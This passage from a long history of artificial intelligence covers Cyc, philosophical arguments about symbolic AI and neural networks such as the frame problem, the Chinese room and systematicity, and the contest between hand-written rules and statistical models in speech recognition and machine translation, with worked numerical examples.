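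Another problem was that experts thought about the same subject in different terms. The team had no method for getting them to agree, so it put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

### Cyc

Lenat thought a single project could solve both problems. If a computer had common sense, an expert system could fall back on it when its own rules didn't cover a case. The computer could also eventually learn by reading, so people would no longer have to write its rules. He started Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", in the early 1980s at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Texas. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to write down enough knowledge for the program to learn the rest from books and newspapers.

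Cyc's staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language based on logic. One technique was to take a sentence from a newspaper and write down what its writer had assumed readers already knew, such as that dead people don't buy things. A large collection of such statements soon contradicts itself. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team therefore divided Cyc into thousands of contexts, each of which only had to be internally consistent, so a statement could be true in fiction and false in biology.

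In 1994 the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the Cyc project with a long list of everyday questions. The staff had demonstrations ready, but Pratt wanted to test Cyc on questions its builders hadn't chosen. It seemed to him that Cyc's half a million statements had little to do with what his questions required. A private company took over the project that year, when MCC began to break up, and it still develops and licenses Cyc.

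Lenat died in August 2023. A retrospective in Communications of the ACM reports that Cyc had grown to 30 million rules but that Lenat's grand vision never materialised, partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. It gives figures of 400 researchers and more than $500 million for the project, though these may be totals for all of MCC. In a 2025 obituary for Cyc, Yuxi Liu estimates that the project took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades. If he is right, it received roughly as much work as Lenat had asked for, and Cyc still never became able to learn the rest by reading. Liu found no public evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and complained of the company's secrecy. Cyc never had a public trial like MYCIN's, so outsiders can't say how well it worked on less ambitious tasks.

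A few weeks before Lenat died, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus published a paper that proposed combining Cyc with large language models. They thought the models could help supply Cyc with knowledge, and Cyc could check the models' reasoning.

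## Arguments in principle for and against symbolic AI

From the 1960s to the early 1990s, philosophers and some AI researchers made half a dozen well-known arguments against symbolic AI and two against neural networks. These were about what any program of a certain kind could ever do, not just how particular programs performed in trials and deployments. Enough has happened since then to check whether the arguments were right.

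### The combinatorial explosion

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player about 250. If a program looks ahead by trying every move, counting each player's turn as one move, the number of positions at the end of its search is:

| Game | 4 moves ahead | 8 moves ahead | Time for 8 moves at a billion positions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (35 branches) | 1.5 million | 2.3 trillion | 38 minutes |
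| Go (250 branches) | 3.9 billion | 15 billion billion | about 480 years |

Faster machines help very little against this growth, since a computer 35 times as fast can search only one move further in chess. Symbolic programs that solve toy problems by search should therefore fail on real ones. The mathematician James Lighthill made this a central criticism in his 1973 report on British AI.

The usual reply is that a program can skip some branches of the tree without any risk. If a chess program has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then sees that one reply to another move lets the opponent win, it can reject that second move without examining the other replies. This method, alpha-beta pruning, cuts the 2.3 trillion chess positions to about 3 million if the program happens to try the best moves first. To skip more, the program needs rules of thumb, which someone has to supply.

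The argument was right that search needs good guidance. Pruning, fast hardware and hand-tuned scoring were enough for Deep Blue in chess, but nobody managed to write good rules for judging a position in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a top professional in a match, used neural networks to suggest moves and score positions, but it still searched a tree.

Most symbolic researchers, including Newell and Simon, already accepted the point. The field responded to the explosion by adding more knowledge by hand, the opposite of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton later recommended in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

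### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Hubert Dreyfus, who then taught philosophy at MIT, ridiculed such forecasts in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and developed his case in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. With some of his later examples, it goes roughly like this:

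1. Beginners follow explicit rules. A learner driver changes gear at a certain speed because the instructor said so.
2. Experts don't. An experienced driver responds to the whole situation, using a background of bodily skills, purposes and customs that nobody taught as a list of facts.
3. To give a program this background, someone would have to write it down as facts and rules. But a rule is useful only to somebody who knows when it applies.
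4. If that knowledge also has to consist of rules, those rules need further rules, and so on without end.

One reply is that the experienced driver may be following rules unconsciously, as linguists think speakers do with grammar. Dreyfus answered that AI researchers were treating this assumption as an established fact. McCarthy's position avoids the dispute because it doesn't depend on how people think. The regress is harder to answer. MYCIN had some rules about when to use other rules, and the regress stopped there because its subject was narrow enough for its builders to foresee most situations. Cyc's builders never managed to do the same for common sense.

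Dreyfus predicted rather well what would happen to hand-written common sense, but he did worse on machines in general. He mocked the chess programs of the day, then lost to one in 1967 in a match that Papert arranged. In 1992 he also doubted neural networks, arguing that a network could not generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Language models have no body, yet they cope with most everyday situations that can be described to them in words.

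Hardly anyone in AI listened at the time. Simon called the RAND paper "garbage", and Dreyfus recalled that his MIT colleagues in AI did not dare be seen eating lunch with him. Some roboticists and connectionists came to hold similar views in the 1980s.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found a related difficulty in 1969 while trying to make logic work for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that an object is blue after someone paints it blue and that it is in the garden after someone moves it there. If a robot paints a chair blue and then carries it into the garden, we can deduce from these rules that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving a chair changes its colour.

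The programmer can add rules, called frame axioms, that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these axioms. A modest program with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000 statements about what doesn't change.

One way out is to assume that things stay the same unless something changes them. Ordinary logic can't express this, because the assumption has to give way to exceptions, and in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore invented logics that let a program withdraw conclusions. McCarthy's version, circumscription, made it possible to prefer the account of events in which the least changes.

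In the mid-1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale found a simple case in which this preference fails. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. (Wikipedia's *Yale shooting problem* notes that Fred later became a turkey.) Two stories fit the rules:

| Action | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
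| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun somehow becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | Nothing changes |

Each story contains two changes, so a program that prefers the fewest has no reason to conclude that Fred is dead.

Yoav Shoham proposed putting changes off for as long as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, since the unwanted story has a change during the wait. It gives a silly answer for a car that somebody parks on Monday and finds missing on Wednesday, because the program concludes that the thief came at the last possible moment. Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 works better. It uses one rule for each property, listing everything that can affect it:

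- The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action wasn't shooting.
- Fred is alive after an action if he was alive before and the action wasn't shooting him with a loaded gun.

Neither rule includes waiting, so waiting changes nothing. The program with 500 properties now needs about 500 such rules instead of 50,000. The drawback is that the programmer must have thought of every cause of change, including unlikely ones, such as a chair changing color because somebody moved it into a vat of paint.

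The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. Some experts had never considered the Yale example important. In an online debate between Murray Shanahan and Hayes (1998), Hayes wrote that it didn't seem to him to be a problem. Shanahan replied that the story about Fred should be distinguished from the difficulty it exposes in certain solutions. Planning programs had also avoided the frame problem in practice. STRIPS, which planned for the robot Shakey around 1970, listed the facts that each action adds and deletes and left all the others unchanged.

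Philosophers took up a wider version of the frame problem. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it should update its record of where the cup is. If the cup had a spoon in it, the robot should update the spoon's location too, but it shouldn't waste time on the room temperature or the date. Jerry Fodor argued that almost any fact could turn out to be relevant to almost any action, so there's no way to mark off in advance the facts worth checking. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

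One reply is that computers are good at looking things up. A search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first had to decide that those words were relevant. Another reply is that people also overlook consequences, so a robot only needs to be about as good as we are. Fodor accepted that people have limits but objected that this doesn't explain how they choose what to consider.

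Fodor's claim that relevance is a fundamental barrier to a computational account of this kind of thinking now looks too strong. Language models compute, for each word, how much weight to give to every earlier word, and they pick out what matters in a described situation much better than any hand-written system did. But they still miss things, and nobody can yet state the general principle they use, if there is one. Fodor's argument has held up only for relevance rules written by people.

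The frame problem led some symbolic AI researchers to doubt their approach. McDermott, who had spent years formalising common sense in logic, published a paper in 1987 explaining why he had lost faith in that programme. Others kept working on the frame problem and solved its technical version, but by then much of the field had turned to other work.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published an argument aimed at claims that programs like Schank's understood stories. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which happen to be excellent answers. The argument has three steps:

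- A computer program works on symbols only by their form.
- Searle in the room does everything the program does, and he doesn't understand Chinese.
- So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The most common answer to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. He replied that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents say that the memorised program would then be a second system running in his head, and that asking Searle wouldn't show what it understands. The two sides disagree about whether the person's failure to understand settles the matter, and nobody has found a test for this that both accept. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and motors. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

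Searle's argument implies nothing about how well programs can perform, because he assumes that their answers are perfect. It also applies to neural networks, because a person could do their arithmetic by hand. Searle extended it to them in 1990 by imagining a gym full of people who act as the neurons. So even if he was right, his argument can't explain why researchers moved from symbolic programs to learned ones. The journal printed more than two dozen commentaries with the original paper, most of them critical, and few AI researchers changed what they were doing.

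### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a research problem. He compared a symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. The program's symbols mean something to the programmer, but nothing connects them to the world for the program itself.

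Newell and Simon would have denied this. SHRDLU could use its symbol for a block to move its simulated arm to that block, which was enough for the symbol to designate the block in their sense. But SHRDLU's world was itself made of symbols, and Winograd had connected the symbol to the block by hand.

Harnad proposed that neural networks would learn to recognise basic categories from sensory input and that a symbolic system would combine the names of those categories. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse".

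Harnad's proposal predicted about half of what followed. Since around 2021 researchers have trained networks on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and the networks learn to connect words to what things look like without anyone writing the connections by hand. But most of these systems have no separate symbolic level. Language models trained on text alone also use words competently, which Harnad's dictionary argument would not lead one to expect. His defenders can say that such a model still doesn't know what its words refer to, but this makes the claim hard to test. Symbol grounding became a standard topic in robotics and cognitive science. It persuaded people that symbols had to be connected to the world, which is a weaker conclusion than that AI should abandon them.

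### Brooks and robots without a central model

Shakey looked at its surroundings, updated a symbolic description of them, worked out a plan and then carried it out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued from the mid-1980s that this was the wrong design. In his view, a central model is always slightly wrong and out of date, and the robot must stop to repair it before it can act. The robot doesn't need such a model, because it can look at the world whenever it needs information. Brooks also argued that reasoning is probably the easy part, because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and only a tiny fraction of that time to get from apes to people who could do logic. He concluded that engineers should build complete, simple creatures first.

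His robots had layers that each connected sensing directly to action. The lowest layer steered away from obstacles. The next made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override the one beneath it, but if the higher layer failed, the lower ones carried on. One robot, Herbert, went round the laboratory's offices without a map, collecting empty drink cans.

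David Kirsh objected in 1991 that much of what people do, such as planning next week's journey, concerns things they can't currently see. Dreyfus liked the general direction but thought the robots reacted only to a few fixed features, so they would "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Brooks was right that seeing and moving were harder than they looked. His company iRobot sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners, and the first ones had no map. Later models do build maps, as do self-driving cars, because it is inefficient to clean a house or cross a city without one. He seems to have been wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, since machines without bodies could write essays before robots could do most kinds of housework. He won over many roboticists, but people working on language or expert systems had little reason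 to change.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Symbolic researchers also made arguments in principle against their rivals. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) dealt with machines like those Rosenblatt had built, in which a single output unit adds up weighted inputs and produces a "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

The simplest thing such a unit can't learn, if it has only the two inputs to go on, is "one or the other but not both", known as XOR. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit has to meet four conditions:

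- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
- With only the first on, the answer must be "yes", so w₁ is greater than t.
- With only the second on, w₂ must be greater than t.
- With both on, the answer must be "no", so w₁ + w₂ can't be greater than t.

The two middle conditions require w₁ + w₂ to be greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t. This violates the last condition, so no choice of weights satisfies them all.

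Minsky and Papert's machines were a little more capable than this. They had a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the output unit, and only the weights after the detectors could change. If one detector can receive the whole image, such a machine can compute anything, so the question is how much of the image each detector has to receive. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, works through their two best-known results. The machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd, which is XOR for many inputs, only if at least one detector receives every point. It can tell whether a figure is in one piece only if the detectors receive more points as the image grows, many hundreds for an image of 100 by 100.

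The second proof is short for detectors that each cover only a small circle. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a change at either end alone joins the pieces, but changes at both ends leave them separate. If the original figure scores −1 and the threshold is 0, each change alone must add more than 1 to the score. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up, and the figure with both changes scores more than 1. The machine therefore wrongly classifies it as connected.

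Minsky and Papert proved nothing of this kind about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. One hidden unit is enough to compute XOR. Each input has a weight of 1 to the output, and the hidden unit, which switches on only when both inputs are on, sends the output −2. The output's total is then 0 with no inputs on, 1 with one and 0 with both, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. Neural network researchers knew this well before 1969, but they didn't know how to train the hidden units. On that question Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem.

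Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or easily tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. If a perceptron is a model of human perception, then failing at these tasks doesn't count against it. He added that researchers had always regarded the simple perceptron as a first step. Both points were fair, but he could not show a method for taking the next step.

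The theorems are still true, but the judgement about deeper networks turned out to be wrong. Backpropagation trained hidden units in 1986. Papert was unimpressed at first. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he pointed out that a network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn XOR, and he thought people were seriously exaggerating the power of the new methods.

### How researchers used *Perceptrons*

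Many people came to believe that the book had killed neural networks by proving that they couldn't work. Minsky encouraged this belief around 1981, when he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

The dates don't fit very well. Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved, found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing because it could not train networks with several layers. The group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its funding ran out in 1966 and later built Shakey. Only Rosenblatt's group at Cornell remained, and he died in 1971. But drafts and talks had spread the book's main arguments by the mid-1960s, so it probably had some effect before publication.

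Most people came to treat Minsky and Papert's proofs about one-layer networks as a proof about all neural networks. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this to the fact that symbolic AI was becoming established and the story made its position look justified. Newell and Simon's remark that their hypothesis had no specific rivals is an example. Papert largely agreed that people had misread the proofs. He admitted to some hostility, and said that he and Minsky were partly motivated by the money and effort they saw going to waste. He also wrote that AI researchers' preference for universal mechanisms made it almost inevitable that people would treat their book as proof "that neural nets were universally bad".

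Olazaran goes further and argues that neither side's case was intrinsically superior at the time. That seems too generous to the perceptron side. Nobody could train a network with several layers, which gave a researcher in 1969 a good reason to work on something else, though not to conclude that nobody would ever manage it.

### The argument from systematicity

By the late 1980s the training problem was no longer an objection, and Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), offered a different one. Their premises were:

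1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Nobody has a mind consisting of, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts.
2. Symbolic theories explain this. If a thought is a structure made of the parts "John", "loves" and "the girl", a mind that can build one arrangement can build the other.
3. A connectionist network could have one unit or pattern for the first thought and an unrelated one for the second. It could then have either without the other.
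4. So a network is not an explanation of thought, unless it is merely the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

They compared a mind without structure to a traveller with a phrase book, who can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that it's raining.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that networks owed an explanation and tried to give one, using vectors (lists of numbers) for both things and roles. Let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To put something in a role, multiply each number in the first list by each number in the second. Adding the results gives a pattern over four units:

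| Thought | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| The girl loves John | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Multiplying each row by the lover vector (1, 1), adding the products and halving the sum shows who does the loving. The result is (1, 0), John, for the first thought and (0, 1), the girl, for the second. The same units hold both thoughts, and a network that can represent one can represent the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that "John" isn't present in such a pattern, only recoverable from it, so it can't cause anything. They also said that a network doesn't have to work this way.

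The same complaint applies to symbolic systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a program using the symbols "John", "loves" and "Mary" can be written to produce only some of the possible combinations. Having parts therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will recombine them. Symbolic theorists answer, correctly, that such a program would be contrived, but this weakens their claim from what must happen to what is natural. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected more simply that connectionists had already been trying to build networks with structured representations.

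### Testing networks for systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn mostly relied on examples, whereas Lake and Baroni (2023) ran an experiment in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language, in which strings of nonsense words stood for rows of coloured circles, and then asked for the meaning of 10 new strings. One word might mean red, and another "repeat the previous colour three times". People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. Lake and Baroni also trained a standard network on a series of different small languages of this kind, so that it had to learn how to work out a new language from a few examples. It got 82.4%, and its best version made no mistakes if it always gave its most probable answer.

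The match between the network's 82.4% and people's 80.7% is less remarkable than it looks, because the researchers deliberately added mistakes to the training data at about the rate people made them. The better evidence is that a network with no built-in symbols could do the task at all.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the same kind of language and changed the questions. One of their strings has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red. "Blue thrice" gives three blues. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. With different words and colours in the same places, the network got this right in 46% of cases, though it had no trouble with a nearly identical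 string. Other results were also odd:

- Of 100 random strings, it was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25.
- On the "surround" string, it did much worse when the new colour was yellow (16%) than when it was green (62%).
- It could learn a word for repeating a colour between two and eight times, the range in its training, but not nine times or even once.

A person who understood the rules wouldn't behave like this, though Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on the new strings. They also tested only one small network with very narrow training, so their results are weak evidence about large language models. For those, they cite Lake and Baroni's own finding that GPT-4 got 58% on the original task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a figure for current models would be more useful.

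*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes a more favourable view of neural networks. It finds better evidence of systematic behaviour in large language models than in earlier networks. It adds that people aren't perfectly systematic either, so a network with some human-like lapses may model them better than a set of rules does. Learned models now also find proofs that proof checkers accept, which is difficult without combining known steps in new ways.

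But how a system behaves and how it represents things are different questions, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about representation. They never denied that a network could behave systematically. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) suggests that a training method that reliably produces structured representations would count against them. Large models may come close to this, but researchers would have to look inside them to show it.

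Many people took Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a warning that networks would never handle language, and that forecast was wrong. As Fodor and Pylyshyn meant it, the argument implied very little about engineering. It persuaded many philosophers and some psychologists, and it gave connectionists a problem they worked on for years. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) already lists half a dozen attempts to solve it. The engineers who were then training networks to read handwriting and recognise speech could ignore the problem, because their systems didn't have to explain why people think as they do.

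## Contests between written rules and learned models

Engineers mostly wanted to know which system worked better on a given task, so they could leave questions about thought and understanding to philosophers. They compared systems on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with shared data and a single score. Learned models eventually won most of these contests, but several of the wins came later than people remember, and some of the winners contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge.

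### ARPA's speech project

In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, at other times DARPA) started a five-year project to build machines that understand speech. A study group under Newell had set the targets. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a highly artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. A sentence counted as understood if the system sent the right query to its database, even if it got a word wrong.

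In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues show how quickly uncertainty builds up in speech. If a listener can't distinguish "tell" from "till" or "rings" from "brings", one short phrase has four readings, from "tell Bob rings" to "till Bob brings". Their program at Carnegie Mellon, Hearsay-II, divided the work among independent modules, each with a condition and an action, like a large production rule. The modules wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", with separate levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Each guess had a rating, and the program worked on the most promising ones first.

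When a user asked a database of research papers "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", Hearsay-II also built phrases beginning "are you" and "are Reddy cited by" before it settled on the right sentence. It needed its grammar because the module that identified words from sound alone found only about 75% of the words spoken, and on average ranked a correct word fourth or fifth against about 20 rivals.

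Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, used the same grammar much more simply. A program combined the grammar, each word's possible pronunciations and the ways neighbouring words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours to compute. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. To recognise speech, Harpy moved through the network from left to right, keeping only the paths that scored close to the best one so far. This method, called beam search, usually examined only about 3% of the nodes.

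| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Average number of words that could come next | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 1 | 22 | 33 or 46, in two versions of the task | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM (from the company BBN) | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% |

Erman and colleagues warn that the four results are hard to compare because HWIM and SDC had to choose among many more possible words. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II did the same task on the same test data, and Harpy was faster and more accurate. Erman and colleagues thought Harpy won partly because it could keep considering weak-looking paths for longer. It also had better rules for the joins between words and had received much more debugging.

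The 1976 result favoured a large, simple search over a clever, selective one. It did not show that learning worked better, because all four systems relied on grammars and pronunciations that people had written. Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's design to struggle with tasks that needed more complicated knowledge, though they noted that cheaper memory might help.

Carnegie Mellon also had a statistical system, James Baker's Dragon. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek called it clearly the best recogniser of the ARPA project. Dragon is not among the four systems in the final comparison, and Jelinek was hardly a neutral judge, since he had persuaded IBM to hire Baker and his wife Janet, who worked on Dragon with him.

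### Jelinek's group at IBM

IBM began its own speech research in 1972. According to Jelinek, who soon took over the group, it did so because it feared that sales would dry up once computers were powerful enough for everybody's needs, and speech recognition promised to use a great deal of computing. Jelinek was an information theorist. As a student at MIT he had sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser made him finish his doctorate first.

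Three linguists joined the group at the start. Around 1978 the group moved from artificial sentences to real English and needed a way to estimate how likely a string of words was. One of the linguists had told his colleagues not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, and they counted words instead. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* repeats Jelinek's notorious joke that his systems improved every time he fired a linguist.

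The group treated speech as a message that has passed through a noisy channel. The speaker has some words W in mind, and the recogniser receives only sounds A. It should choose the words that are most probable given the sounds, and Bayes' theorem gives that probability as

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) ÷ P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate W, so the recogniser can ignore it and look for the W that makes P(A | W) × P(W) largest. The acoustic model estimates the first factor, the probability that these words would produce these sounds. The language model estimates the second, the probability that anybody would say these words. Splitting the problem this way is practical because only the acoustic model has to be trained on transcribed recordings, which are expensive, while the language model can be trained on text alone.

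### Choosing between "tell" and "till"

IBM's acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, a set of states with fixed probabilities of staying in a state or moving to another. At each moment, the current state produces a symbol according to its own probabilities. The states are "hidden" because an observer sees only the symbols. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current state. IBM's recogniser converted each hundredth of a second of speech into one of 200 sound symbols.

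Suppose the model for "tell" has three states, T, E and L, in that order, and the model for "till" has T, I and L. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that at each step a model has a 50% chance of staying in its current state and a 50% chance of moving on. T always produces the symbol "t", and L always produces "l". E produces "e" 60% of the time and "i" 40%, while I produces "i" 80% of the time and "e" 20%.

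The recogniser receives t, i, i, l. In either model, the only route that can produce this is to move on from T, stay once in the vowel, and move on to L. The probability of those three steps is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. For "tell", the vowel state must also produce "i" twice, so the total is 0.125 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.02. For "till", it is 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the sound alone favours "till" by four to one.

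Now suppose that the next word is clearly "Bob", and that in a large collection of text 50 sentences in a million begin "tell Bob" and only 2 begin "till Bob".

| Words | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell Bob | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| till Bob | 0.08 | 0.000002 | 0.00000016 |

"Tell Bob" comes out about six times as likely as the alternative, although nobody has written a rule about either word. In a real system many routes could produce the same symbols, and the program looks for the most probable one. It learns the probabilities from training data. It starts with rough guesses, uses them to work out which state probably produced each symbol, re-estimates the probabilities from the result, and repeats. Each round leaves the model fitting the training data at least as well as the last.

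For the language model, IBM estimated each word's probability from the two words before it. Even a huge text contains only a fraction of the possible three-word sequences, and a zero would rule out a sentence however clearly the speaker had said it. So the group mixed three frequencies, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a word has never followed the previous two, follows the previous one 2% of the time, and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability is

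0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

This removed the zeros on which Chomsky's argument about "colorless green ideas" had relied.

Linguists also objected that a hidden Markov model is a finite-state machine, and Chomsky had proved that no such machine can generate exactly the sentences of English. Huang, who worked on the later Carnegie Mellon recognisers, replies with Baker and Reddy in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that the model is an approximation and makes no assumption about what language really is. They add that if some earlier context matters, the designer can give it its own states.

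By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora, named after a typist who in 1923 typed 147 words a minute for an hour. It recognised 5,000 words if the speaker paused between them and had first recorded training sentences. Jelinek recalled keeping a promise to management that it would run in essentially real time, but Communications of the ACM reports that a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. The group's slogan, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Signal Symbol Measure Model*, was "There's no data like more data." IBM's largest supply of text was about 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had typed into computers to defend itself in an antitrust case.

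### The common task method

DARPA had little enthusiasm for speech after 1976, and memories of earlier promises made it cautious. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior manager at Bell Labs, had written that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. Koch and Peterson describe how DARPA came back to the subject in the mid-1980s, when expert systems were disappointing their backers and research money was getting scarce. Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed in 1985 to make research groups compete. The arrangement, which became the common task method, worked roughly like this:

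1. DARPA chooses a task, such as transcribing recorded sentences, and a way to score it.
2. Every group receives the same examples to develop its system on.
3. The groups run their systems on new recordings that they have not seen.
4. The best score wins the grant, but every group must explain its methods to the others.

The third step dealt with the weakness of demonstrations like SHRDLU's, because nobody could prepare a program for recordings they had never heard. The score was usually the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "tell Bob the news" and the program prints "till Bob news", one of the four words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 50%.

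This gave DARPA a way to measure in numbers what its money had bought, and it let researchers avoid the question of what intelligence is. But DARPA now chose the problems they worked on. Mark Liberman, a linguist formerly at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared it to being back in first grade. Most groups took part anyway because money was so short.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

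Charles Wayne, who took over the speech programme from Sears, organised the first contest in 1987. Documentation at the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of language data, dates the first tests to March and October 1987, with more in June 1988 and twice in 1989. In Koch and Peterson's account, the first contest had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon, which had produced Hearsay-II and Harpy, entered a system of hand-written rules, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model. The Markov model won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and might have been lucky. In 1988 five more teams took part, and the Markov model beat the rules decisively.

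Part of this account comes from John Makhoul, who helped to build the BBN system, so he may remember the victory as cleaner than it was. But the losing side's later work supports it, because the people who knew the most about writing speech rules stopped relying on them. Huang and colleagues, including Reddy, describe the Carnegie Mellon laboratory's next systems, Sphinx-I (1987) and Sphinx-II (1992), as using hidden Markov models throughout. Sphinx-II had the best accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

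Linguists had dismissed these models as "dumb engineering", according to Makhoul, partly because nobody had enough data or computing power to train them properly. The Markov models lost their lead in turn from about 2010, when neural networks replaced the part that matched sounds to states and error rates fell sharply again.

### Candide against Systran

In 1987 Jelinek's colleagues applied the same formula to translation from French to English. They pretended that the writer of a French sentence F had thought of an English sentence E, which the noisy channel had turned into French. To translate F, they looked for the E that makes P(F | E) × P(E) largest. None of them spoke French. When they submitted their first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected the paper, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science."

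Their training text was the record of the Canadian parliament, which appears in both languages. The program had to learn which words correspond, though nobody had marked the correspondences. Suppose there are only two sentence pairs, "the dog" / "le chien" and "the book" / "le livre". At first every French word is equally likely to come from either English word in its pair, so each one gets half of the credit:

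- "The" collects half a point for "le" from each pair, and half a point each for "chien" and "livre". Its translation is now "le" with a probability of 50%, and 25% for each of the others.
- "Dog" collects half a point each for "le" and "chien", so it is still undecided.
- In the next round, "chien" gives twice as much credit to "dog" as to "the", because "dog" now has twice the probability of producing it. "The" moves to 60% for "le", and "dog" to 57% for "chien".

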